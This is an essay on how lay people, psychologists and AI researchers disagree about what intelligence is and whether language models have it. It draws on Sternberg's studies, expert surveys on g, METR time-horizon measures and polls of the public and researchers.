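# Lay and Expert Disagreement About What Intelligence Requires

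## Who disagrees, and about what

People with no training in psychology or computer science often disagree with specialists about what intelligence requires and whether a machine can have it, and the specialists also disagree with one another. Psychologists have tried to measure intelligence in people for more than a century, computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1950s, and everybody else uses the word about children, colleagues, dogs and now chatbots. Linn (1989), in *Intelligence*, attributed part of the disagreement to intelligence being both a scientific concept and a folk concept, so that two people can mean different things by the word and misunderstand each other.

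Suppose a chatbot helps a tenant handle a dispute with her landlord. It finds the relevant clause in her forty-page lease, points out a deadline she had overlooked, and drafts a letter she is happy to sign. She tells her brother, a machine learning researcher, that the chatbot is plainly intelligent. He answers that it only predicts words. His remark has a basis, because today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). These are neural networks that engineers first train to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and then usually train further, for instance to follow instructions.

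The two could argue like this for hours, because neither has said what the disagreement is about. Perhaps they disagree only about the word "intelligent". She uses it for anything that can handle a problem like hers, and he keeps it for things that grasp what they are writing about. If each wrote down what the chatbot did that evening, and what it would do with another lease tomorrow, the two lists might match. If they did, more testing would be a waste of time. Each of them needs to say what they meant without using the word, and see whether they still disagree.

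They may instead differ about what the system can do. He expects it to fail when a lease has odd wording or when the deadline depends on two conflicting clauses, but she expects it to cope. This is a factual question, and they could largely answer it by trying the system on a dozen leases and having somebody who knows tenancy law check the results.

Disagreement about evidence is harder to settle. Suppose they run the trial and the chatbot gets eleven of the twelve leases right. She considers the matter settled. He replies that the training text probably included thousands of tenancy disputes, so the eleven successes may show little more than recall, and the one failure is the interesting result. Another dozen leases wouldn't persuade him, because he would discount them for the same reason. They might make progress by agreeing, before the next trial, which result would count against each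 of their views. They could, for example, use a lease written under rules invented that day, which no training text could have contained.

People switch between these disagreements without noticing. "It only predicts words" could be a claim about the word "intelligence" (nothing that works by prediction deserves the name), about ability (prediction will fail on hard cases) or about evidence (fluent text doesn't count as evidence of intelligence). Anyone who replies has to guess which is meant, and may well misread it.

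### Lay people and experts

The brother is more of an expert than his sister on only some of the questions in their conversation. An expert here is someone with training or research experience in the matter at issue, and a lay person is someone without it. He is the expert on how engineers train a language model. He is probably a lay person on what psychologists have learned from a century of testing people, though he may not feel like one. Neither of them is a lawyer, so they are both lay people on whether the letter was any good, and her satisfaction with it is weak evidence of its quality.

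Expertise is specific to a field. A specialist in IQ tests knows how stable scores are over a lifetime, what they predict and how well, but may have no idea how a language model works. A machine-learning engineer knows how the model was built and where such systems tend to fail, but may never have read a paper on human reasoning. A philosopher of mind knows which arguments from behaviour to understanding have failed before, and why, but might be unable to read the code. Psychology alone has several such divisions. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, testing specialists, developmental psychologists, learning psychologists and cognitive psychologists each stress different aspects of intelligence in their definitions and research.

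All of these people, the tenant included, also have an implicit theory of intelligence, an idea of it that they use in everyday judgement without having stated it. Sternberg (2000), in *The Concept of intelligence*, gives examples of important decisions that depend on such theories. Parents use them to decide at what age to correct a child's speech, interviewers to decide whom to hire, and people in general to choose whom to date. An explicit theory is a stated account that researchers can test against data. Training supplies explicit theories, but there is no reason to think that it removes the implicit one. A psychologist who scores tests and also interviews job candidates probably uses both.

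In *Can We Define Intelligence?* (Haier, Sternberg and Flynn, 2016), the intelligence researcher James Flynn held that the concept has to serve two purposes. Scientific theories need measurable quantities, for example to test whether IQ scores predict school achievement, or whether a rival test with practical and creative items predicts it better. A more general concept makes no predictions but puts the various tests into context. Much of the confusion between lay people and experts comes from mistaking statements about a measured quantity for statements about the general concept. Linn observed that popular definitions also imply that intelligence is inherited and unchangeable. A parent told a child's test score may therefore read much more into it than the psychologist meant.

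### How much expert definitions vary

Experts have not agreed on a definition of intelligence that lay people could borrow. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of fourteen leading investigators. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, report that these researchers emphasised the ability to learn and the ability to adapt to the environment. Two years later the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests test, a definition that Sternberg and Kaufman call empty and circular. Boring's definition stops arguments about the word, but it gives no guidance to anyone designing a test or assessing an untested machine.

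In 1986 Sternberg and Detterman repeated the exercise in *What is Intelligence?*, with two dozen short essays. The contributors came from psychometrics (the science of mental testing), from cognitive, developmental, educational and cross-cultural psychology, and from artificial intelligence. They gave about as many definitions as there were essays.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), is the largest collection of this sort, with seventy-odd definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some differ only in wording, but others would settle the siblings' argument by definition. The psychologist Walter Bingham defined intelligence as the ability of an *organism* to solve new problems, so the chatbot does not qualify, however well it reads leases. The AI researcher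 David Fogel included any system that adapts its behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments, which leaves the question open. For Roger Schank, also an AI researcher, intelligence means getting better over time, so a chatbot that handled every lease perfectly but never improved would fall short. The psychologist Anne Anastasi tied the term to the abilities required for survival and advancement within a particular culture, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a language model.

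In these lists, understanding or comprehension appears in 12 of the 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements, but in none of the 18 from AI researchers. Ten of the researchers' definitions refer to goals or ends, while none in the dictionary group mentions goals. The sample is small and Legg and Hutter chose the extracts, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, dictionaries record how people in general use a word, and the split suggests that everyday usage tends to emphasise understanding while people who build machines tend to emphasise success. The siblings reverse this pattern, since she is impressed by what the chatbot achieved and he asks whether anything in it understands. Knowing whether someone is a layperson or an expert is therefore not enough to tell how they define intelligence.

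Legg and Hutter were more struck by the overlap among the definitions. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They consider learning and understanding, which many of the other definitions name outright, to be implicit in theirs because these capacities enable an agent to succeed.

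That last step is reasonable for someone who wants a general measure, but a sceptic would reject it. If understanding is whatever enables wide success, then enough success proves understanding, and the definition rules out the brother's objection. But if a system could succeed widely without understanding, the definition omits something that most dictionaries include. Legg and Hutter found real agreement about intelligence in general, but it doesn't extend to particular cases. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a survey of 303 researchers. Respondents largely agreed on the criteria for intelligence but split over whether current systems are intelligent, with 29% saying that they are.

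Artificial general intelligence (AGI) raises all of these difficulties and some new ones. The term usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, but it has no agreed definition. An early definition by the AI researcher Peter Voss, collected by Legg and Hutter, requires a system that can learn an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills by itself and improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. A machine might well have that breadth without being able to improve itself, so two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived should probably first check that they mean the same thing by the term.

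### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Views about what machines can do go out of date, lately within months, whereas a view about what a word means can stay sound for decades, so it matters when somebody formed a view about machines. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, which by his own account far outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same work proved a generalised form of the hypothesis, according to International Business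 Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as "super excited" but also reports his remark that no human yet fully understands the proof. For longer practical work, the usual measure is the "time horizon" used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on the day of Alpöge's release that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

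Earlier values of the same measure show roughly how capable AI systems were when people formed older opinions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in late 2022, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes in March 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The series is rough because METR has changed its tasks over time. Still, someone whose opinion comes from trying a chatbot in 2022 is describing a very different system from current ones. The researchers in the survey by Højer and colleagues answered between November 2024 and January 2025, when horizons were still under an hour.

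People often misread METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on each task. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

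The tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

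Experts draw opposite conclusions from results like these. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models do in real work. He calculates from internal figures at two AI companies that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale would be 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to a project, and Naam grants that someone who knows the field well may be as much as ten times faster. Even a full factor of ten would leave a factor of three or four to explain.

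The gap also depends on how much reliability one requires. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. So success in real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, and an agent that is reliable only on 15-minute tasks still finishes a fair share of half-day ones. Success also varies by type of task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

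This argument involves no lay people and doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". METR and Naam agree on many of the facts. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. They disagree about how much one can infer about a working day from a timed, self-contained task. Running more of the same tasks would not settle that, just as another dozen leases would not settle the disagreement between the tenant and her brother.

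## What lay people and psychologists say human intelligence is

The tenant and her brother both learned the word "intelligent" by hearing it used about people. Lay people and psychologists agree more than one might expect about what an intelligent person is like, and most of their disagreements are about tests. If they meant different things by the word even when describing people, they would have little chance of agreeing about a chatbot.

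### What an intelligent person does

In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg (1980) compared lay people and psychologists directly in three experiments, which he republished with Conway, Ketron and Bernstein in 1981. The researchers first asked people who were studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for a train to list behaviours typical of "intelligence", "academic intelligence", "everyday intelligence" or "unintelligence".

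Experts on intelligence and a group of lay people, this time without students, then rated the behaviours on these lists for, among other things, how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person and how important it was to the concept of intelligence. Sternberg (1985) later called the two groups "surprisingly similar" in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*.

The team analyzed the ratings using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. The lay ratings formed three groups. Practical problem-solving included reasoning logically and seeing all sides of a problem. Verbal ability included speaking clearly and conversing well. Social competence included accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and showing an interest in the world at large.

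Lay people and experts seem to differ only slightly on the social factor, even though it includes behavior that few people would expect an IQ test to reward, such as admitting a mistake. The experts' ratings produced similar factors, and Sternberg (1983), in *Components of Individual Differences in Human Intelligence*, wrote that both groups believed in "social/practical" abilities, the skills people use on everyday problems. Lay people treated getting on with others as a separate factor, while Sternberg's broader label combines it with coping with life in general.

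However, the experiment's design made agreement likely. The experts rated a list that lay people had written, so they could give an item a low rating but couldn't add one that was missing. The list also included both intelligent and unintelligent behaviour, and almost any two groups would rate good reasoning well above poor reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts recognise the lay description of an intelligent person, but weaker evidence that they would have given the same description unprompted.

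People also use this picture of intelligence when they judge one another. In the third experiment, lay people rated the intelligence of fictitious people from written descriptions, and their ratings fitted the picture from the earlier experiments. Sternberg tested this again in 1985 with 40 adults from New Haven and 54 invented letters of recommendation, each four to six sentences long. Gerald, for instance, could grasp complex situations and solve problems well, while Doris thought quickly, questioned society's norms and was absorbed in her studies. Sternberg predicted each letter's rating by averaging how characteristic of intelligence an earlier group of lay people had found the behaviours in it. His predictions correlated at .89 with the readers' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

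The same readers also rated each person's wisdom, and those ratings correlated at .94 with their ratings of intelligence, so they hardly separated the two. A parent who hears that a child is intelligent may therefore assume that the child also has good judgement.

To check whether people's shared picture of intelligence is related to what tests measure, Sternberg and his colleagues asked lay people how well each behaviour described them, and calculated how closely each person's answers resembled the lay ideal. In the 1981 study, this resemblance correlated at .52 with scores on a verbal test of mental ability. In 1985, with 30 adults and a non-verbal test, the correlation was .48. Resemblance to the ideal therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores, which is a good deal for a self-report questionnaire but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

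Sternberg took the result as support for the lay theory. He also pointed out that if the lay theory is wrong, psychologists' theories probably are too, because psychologists derive them largely from their own everyday ideas. This overlap makes the result weaker evidence, since a test and a folk theory can agree either because both reflect something real or because the people who wrote the test grew up with the folk theory.

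### Other professions and other cultures

For his 1985 paper, Sternberg also surveyed experts outside psychology. Professors of art, business, philosophy and physics first listed the behaviours of an ideally intelligent person in their own field. He then asked 200 more professors in each field to rate the lists, and 65 to 85 per field returned their ratings. Thirty lay people rated a list drawn up by other lay people, with no occupation in mind.

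The answers overlapped a lot, but each field leaned towards the skills used in its own work, and these special emphases were absent from the lay theory. The art professors stressed knowledge and the ability to use it in weighing alternatives and seeing analogies. The business professors stressed focusing on the essentials of a problem and seeing where an argument leads. The philosophers emphasised following complex arguments, finding subtle mistakes in them and inventing counterexamples. The physicists emphasised precise mathematical thinking and a quick grasp of the laws of nature.

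Training may bend people's idea of intelligence towards their own field, but Sternberg's results don't establish this. He asked the professors about an ideal person *in their occupation*, so a philosopher who mentioned counterexamples may only have been answering the question. Each field also rated a different list, so the scores can't be compared directly, and fewer than half of the professors in any field replied. Philosophers saw intelligence as closer to creativity (a correlation of .56) than to wisdom (.42), while artists, business professors, physicists and lay people all saw it as closer to wisdom. The wording of the question doesn't obviously explain this difference.

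Ideas about intelligence may differ more between cultures than between academic departments. Sternberg and Kaufman note that many cultures do not share the Western emphasis on mental speed, and that some distrust work done very quickly and value depth of thought instead. Some Western psychologists also stress depth. American lay people associated thinking quickly with intelligence, and a large majority of American testing experts count mental speed as an important part of it. Lay people and experts in the United States may therefore agree partly because they share a culture.

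### One general factor or many abilities

The sharper disagreements begin when psychologists measure intelligence. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on number series, shape analogies and most other mental tests. According to LibreTexts' *Defining and Measuring Intelligence*, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this pattern by proposing that all such tests draw on one underlying quantity, the general intelligence factor, or g.

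His successors proposed different numbers of factors. Louis Thurstone identified seven primary abilities, among them verbal comprehension, reasoning and memory, and J. P. Guilford arrived at 120 factors. They all used factor analysis, which is partly why they could not settle the matter. A single broad factor with some narrow ones beneath it can often summarise a table of correlations about as well as several correlated factors can. Sternberg said that a main reason for the growing disenchantment with the approach was that such theories were hard to tell apart and hard to disprove.

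He also objected that factor analysis relies on differences between people. If every adult had an ability to the same degree, it would produce no differences in scores and so no factor, however essential it was. A list of the factors behind human test scores could therefore omit an ability that everyone tested had but a machine lacked.

Lay people tend to describe intelligence as a collection of abilities, though they don't usually think about factors. Rabbitt, in *Conceptions of Intelligence*, remarks that lay people and psychometricians agree surprisingly well in their definitions. Rabbitt also notes that very few people in either group treat intelligence as one abstract, global property, the view that the psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen had urged. This seems to clash with the popularity of g among specialists.

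The lay theory that intelligence consists of many abilities need not conflict with g, the general factor. The lay theory is about which abilities count as intelligence, while g is about how those abilities vary together from person to person. A psychologist can believe that intelligence consists of many abilities and also that people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others. Similarly, light, quiet and space may usually go together in flats, because expensive flats tend to have all three, but they are still different things. A lay person who rejects g because "there are many ways to be clever" therefore hasn't yet contradicted it, and a strong general factor doesn't prove that there is only one way to be clever.

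The share of experts who accept g depends on who is asked and when. For *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, Snyderman and Rothman sent a questionnaire to 1,020 social scientists and educators in September 1984 and received 661 completed copies. They asked whether intelligence, as tests measure it, is better described as a general factor with subsidiary abilities or as entirely separate faculties. Of the respondents, 58% chose some form of general factor, 13% chose separate faculties, and 16% thought the data favoured neither. This majority is well short of the LibreTexts claim that "virtually all psychologists" now believe in g. The textbook may be describing a later period. It also defines g so broadly, as including abstract reasoning, learning and adapting to new situations, that accepting g comes close to accepting that intelligence exists.

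More recently, Reeve and Charles (2008), in *Survey of opinions on the primacy of g and social consequences*, compared the views of specialists in mental abilities with those of other psychologists. The specialists agreed that g is an important determinant, or at least predictor, of real-world outcomes, that it has no substitute, and that tests of it are valid. They did not agree on whether specific abilities, or combinations of traits outside the cognitive domain, could predict as well as g alone. These two answers are in some tension, because if something else might predict equally well, g might have a substitute for the purpose of prediction. The specialists were also divided on how well g predicts the less technical side of people's work.

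### What the tests miss

Snyderman and Rothman gave their respondents thirteen descriptions of behaviour and asked which were important elements of intelligence. Respondents then marked which of those important elements they thought the most commonly used tests do not measure adequately. The second column of figures includes only people who had called the element important, and the rows are ordered from most to fewest complaints about measurement.

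| Element | Call it important | Of these, say tests measure it inadequately |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 60% | 88% |
| Adapting to one's environment | 77% | 75% |
| Motivation to achieve | 19% | 72% |
| Being directed towards goals | 24% | 64% |
| Sharpness of the senses | 24% | 58% |
| Ability to acquire knowledge | 96% | 42% |
| Solving problems | 98% | 27% |
| Abstract reasoning | 99% | 20% |
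| Competence with language | 71% | 14% |
| Mental speed | 72% | 13% |
| Memory | 81% | 13% |
| Competence in mathematics | 68% | 12% |
| General knowledge | 62% | 11% |

The experts Snyderman and Rothman surveyed agreed with one another more than they realised, at least about the core of intelligence. Nearly all of them endorsed reasoning, problem-solving and learning, as a lay person probably would. But only 53% said that psychologists and educators had reached a consensus on what behaviour counts as intelligent, while 39.5% said they had not.

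Snyderman and Rothman read the table as substantial support for the tests, and they are right about most rows, but the exceptions are large. Most experts who counted creativity or adaptation to the environment as part of intelligence thought that the tests fail to capture it. Over two-fifths said the same about the capacity to acquire knowledge, which almost all the experts considered essential. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. On this evidence, the experts thought the tests' construct validity was good for some parts of intelligence and poor for others.

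Test scores also reflect things that the experts do not count as intelligence. The experts rated how much various personal characteristics matter to test performance, on a scale from 1 (of little importance) to 4 (very important). Attentiveness averaged 3.39, persistence 2.96 and achievement motivation 2.87, though fewer than one in five of the experts had called achievement motivation an element of intelligence. A child's low score may therefore reflect poor reasoning or boredom.

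None of the thirteen descriptions mentions dealing with other people. Respondents could write in additions, but no single addition came from more than 2% of them. This looks like a real difference from the lay ratings in Sternberg's study, where social competence was one of the three main parts of intelligence, since almost no expert added it here. The comparison calls for caution, because people seldom fill in the blank line on a long questionnaire, and some may have taken "adaptation to one's environment" to include other people. Respondents in both studies also mostly judged the items they were given, which came from the public in Sternberg's study and from the researchers in this one.

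Lay people and experts also differ on goals. When Sternberg had 40 students sort the behaviours that lay people rated as most intelligent, one of the resulting groups was the pursuit and attainment of goals. Only 24% of the testing experts counted goal-directedness as important. Achieving goals is central to many of the definitions that AI researchers have proposed, so lay people may be closer to AI researchers than to psychologists on this point.

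### The public, teachers and accepted theory

The public and specialists can agree about what an intelligent person is like and still disagree about the science. Warne and Burton (2020), in *Beliefs about Human Intelligence from a Sample of Teachers and Non-Teachers*, surveyed teachers and members of the American public online and found that both groups' beliefs conflict with currently accepted theories of intelligence. The teachers are the more interesting group because they spend their working lives judging how well children learn, but are mostly lay people on how psychologists measure intelligence.

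Warne and Burton set out to understand why people resist intelligence research, so they treat disagreement with the accepted theory as the thing to explain. That is reasonable where the theory has strong evidence, such as on whether scores predict school results, but less so where specialists disagree. Warne and Burton acknowledge, for example, that some experts oppose using intelligence tests to identify gifted children. If a teacher thinks that a test misses much of what makes a pupil intelligent, most of Snyderman and Rothman's experts agree with her about creativity. In *Myths, Countermyths, and Truths About Intelligence*, Sternberg also urged his colleagues to be cautious in their claims for the tests.

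### How much the agreement among specialists is worth

To survey experts on intelligence, Snyderman and Rothman drew names at random from the membership lists of scholarly organisations. They took larger samples from groups such as educational researchers and measurement specialists than from groups such as sociologists of education and cognitive scientists. They wanted people who knew about testing, but not only people with a stake in it. Just over half of the resulting group were doing or planning research related to intelligence, and about a third had apparently never written an article or chapter on it.

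Reeve and Charles seem to have drawn their specialists from a narrower group. They thank the psychologist Douglas Detterman for the membership database of the International Society for Intelligence Research, which suggests that they found their specialists there. Its members probably know the evidence better than almost anyone. But they have also chosen to spend their careers on the subject, and a psychologist who thought that g was a statistical artefact might never have joined.

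Non-response is a smaller worry for the 1984 survey. About 65% of the questionnaires came back complete, and another 49 people returned theirs to say they weren't qualified, which if anything improved the sample. Snyderman and Rothman also telephoned 40 of the 266 people who had not returned the questionnaire. Most said they were too busy, and on the questions that enough of them answered, their views did not differ significantly from the respondents'. Forty people is too few to detect a modest difference, but a large one would probably have shown up.

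It is harder to tell whether specialists agree because they have seen the same evidence or because they had the same teachers. If training alone were responsible, agreement should weaken among people who trained elsewhere. In the 1984 survey, respondents' backgrounds and levels of expertise predicted little about their answers. Industrial psychologists offer another comparison, since they use tests to select employees and can see how those employees perform. *Controversy and consensus regarding the use of cognitive ability testing in organizations* found a consensus among 703 of them that the tests are valid and provide good but incomplete measures, and that different jobs need different abilities. Opinion was most polarised on whether general cognitive ability has a unique status.

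So groups with different training and different uses for the results share the view that tests measure something useful but miss something important. Support for a special role for g looks strongest among specialists in mental abilities, but this comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions in different decades. If the pattern is real, specialists might be more convinced because they know the evidence best, or people who already believe in g might be more likely to study it.

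An outsider can learn more from the kind of claim specialists are making than from how many of them agree. One can check whether test scores predict exam results by comparing the two, without assuming anything about g. Whether g is a single capacity in the mind or only a convenient summary of correlations depends much more on how one interprets the statistics. A consensus that scores predict exam results therefore deserves more trust than a consensus about what g is, even when the same people hold both views.

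A parent and a school psychologist discussing a child's test score would probably agree about what a clever child is like, except that the parent might give more weight to how the child treats other people. They could still disagree about the score. The evidence on what test scores predict counts against a parent who says the score means nothing, and most of the experts in the 1984 survey would disagree with a psychologist who says it covers everything he and the parent mean by intelligence.

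## What the public and researchers say about machine intelligence

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reported that, in early 2025, 49% of Americans who use LLMs thought the models were smarter than they themselves were. In a survey by Højer and colleagues that closed the same month, only 29% of researchers called current LLM systems intelligent. This twenty-point gap does not show that the public overrates chatbots or that researchers underrate them, though each survey is informative about the people who answered it.

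### What researchers count as intelligence

Højer and colleagues drew up a list of criteria from the definitions that Legg and Hutter had collected and some later literature. They briefly defined ten of these and left respondents to interpret the other three (language understanding, creativity and consciousness) for themselves. They circulated their questionnaire on social media and on mailing lists for fields such as machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence" and, separately, those they thought current LLM systems lack.

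| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in LLM systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar problems | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
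| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

The survey defined generalisation as handling new types of data and situations, and adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. These definitions are so similar that people who ticked one tended to tick the other, so the top three criteria are closer to two, coping with novelty and reasoning logically. The choices varied little by field, occupation or career stage. Researchers ticked understanding about as often as goals, although published definitions by AI researchers mention goals far more.

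Respondents did not agree, however, on whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent: 3% strongly agreed that they are, 27% agreed, 40% disagreed and 31% strongly disagreed (the first two figures add up to 29% before rounding).

Their criteria only partly explain this verdict. About 71% refused to call the systems intelligent, but no more than 59% said that the systems lack reasoning. So at least one respondent in ten refused to call the systems intelligent without saying that they lack reasoning. Some of these respondents probably had another criterion. Others may have been more reluctant to say that a machine can't do something than to withhold a term of praise.

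Only 36% of respondents listed understanding as missing, which surprised Højer and colleagues because many respondents came from fields with a long literature arguing that language models rely on surface patterns. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, language researchers were evenly split on whether models trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense. Opinion may have changed less than it appears, since leaving a box unticked is weaker than stating that the systems do understand. Still, most of these respondents would have agreed with the conclusion of the machine learning researcher who told his sister that her chatbot only predicts words, though perhaps not with his reason.

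### Which researchers said yes

Younger researchers were more willing to call the systems intelligent. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs agreed, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed, though the statistical association with career stage was fairly weak. Senior researchers may be more skeptical because they saw earlier waves of enthusiasm collapse, or simply because they have used the new systems less. Højer and colleagues did not ask how much respondents used LLMs, so they cannot separate these explanations.

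Cognitive scientists were more likely than AI researchers or computational linguists to call LLM systems intelligent, contrary to the common assumption that people who study minds will be the hardest to impress. About 45% of cognitive scientists did so, compared with about 27% of those who gave their field as AI and about 14% of computational linguists. Human-computer interaction was the only field in which a majority called the systems intelligent, but it had only eight respondents.

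Researchers' answers also varied with their goals. Only 16.2% aimed to create intelligent technology, and they were more likely to think that it already existed. Those who aimed to document or criticise technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly. Researchers' goals may influence their judgement, but the reverse is at least as plausible, since few people would devote a career to building something they thought was unachievable.

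Researchers in the survey saw a list of animals and machines and marked the ones they would call intelligent. Nearly everyone marked human adults, and LLM chatbots came between ants and amoebas. The ranking reflects how many researchers would use the word for each. It does not mean that they think an ant is cleverer than a chatbot, since the survey did not ask which could do more. LLM-based agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, got slightly fewer votes than plain chatbots, and this is hard to explain as a judgement of ability. Many respondents apparently reserve the word for living things, or for something that living things do, even though few had ticked "having a body" as a criterion.

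Better measurement might have narrowed these differences, but 62% of respondents believed that no current test adequately measures intelligence. Most therefore can't have based their verdict on a test they considered adequate. Tests of generalisation, which deliberately differ from a system's training material, were the most popular candidate, with 37%. Respondents generally rejected IQ tests, professional exams, the Turing test and averages over many benchmarks.

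Researchers were also unsure what their colleagues thought. About 45% believed most of their peers would share their notion of intelligence, 20% thought they were in the minority, and 35% didn't know. Like the testing experts of 1984, they agreed on the core of the concept more than they realised.

The sample is slanted, since about 240 of the 303 respondents worked or studied in academia, mostly in north-western Europe and North America, and all 303 had volunteered for a survey about intelligence. Another 86 people began the questionnaire but didn't finish, and many of them left after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suspect that they found it hard to specify what they meant by "intelligence". One respondent who finished objected to ranking people or other beings by intelligence at all, and reported choosing criteria only "under duress".

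### Whether more of the same would lead to AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76% of 475 researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding more computing power and data to current AI models would lead to artificial general intelligence.

The 76% may describe only the respondents who chose to answer the questions on AGI, and they may not be typical. Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions about, and AAAI gives the share who did so for some themes, including about 55% for reasoning and 31% for AI with a physical body.

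Reports also differ on what the survey asked. Barfield, in *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, writes that respondents doubted "scaling up current approaches", but the caption above the article mentions only scaling up LLMs. A researcher could doubt that LLMs will become AGI but think that another current method will. Someone who doubts every current approach may still expect AGI soon from a new idea. The 76% were judging one route to AGI, so their answers don't show how intelligent they thought the systems of the day were.

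Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. If that is right, making an LLM larger would not be enough to give it human-level reasoning.

About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and 19% worked in corporate research. Leaders of AI companies were much more optimistic at the time, and Barfield quotes two explanations. Kristian Kersting, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, pointed to the companies' need to justify their investments. Sean O hEigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, suggested that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work at the companies. If the second explanation is right, the academics were less optimistic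 partly because some optimists had already left, and a survey of company researchers would be skewed the other way, so neither group's average would represent expert opinion as a whole.

Both surveys predate the far more capable systems of 2026, so the 29% is best read as a judgment of the chatbots of late 2024. Whether it still applies depends on why respondents didn't call those chatbots intelligent. Those who thought the systems lacked reasoning made a factual claim that later results could overturn, and a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against it. The proof doesn't address the objection that no machine is conscious. In the same survey, 40% agreed that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent, but they were guessing about machines they had not seen, so that figure can't replace a new survey either.

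### What the public says

The 49% comes from a poll of 500 American adults who use LLMs, which the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University commissioned in January 2025. Asked whether the LLMs they use are smarter than they are, 26% chose "a lot smarter" and 23% "a little smarter", which together make up the 49%. Another 18% thought the LLMs were about as smart, 20% thought they were less smart, and 14% didn't know.

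Most of these people probably didn't take "smarter than I am" to mean "superhuman." About half the sample also judged whether the models would surpass human intelligence in the most important ways within the next decade. Only 17% thought this very likely and 36% somewhat likely. Someone who believed it had already happened would hardly have called it somewhat likely. More plausibly, many meant that the chatbot knows more than they do or answers faster, which is true for most people on most subjects.

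Many of the people who made these judgements were also light users. Nearly half of the users used LLMs less than several times a week, and 27% said they were not at all skilled with them. Women were more likely than men to say "a lot smarter" (30% against 20%), and people with college degrees were more likely than others to say "a lot less smart". These differences might equally reflect how people see the chatbot or how they see themselves.

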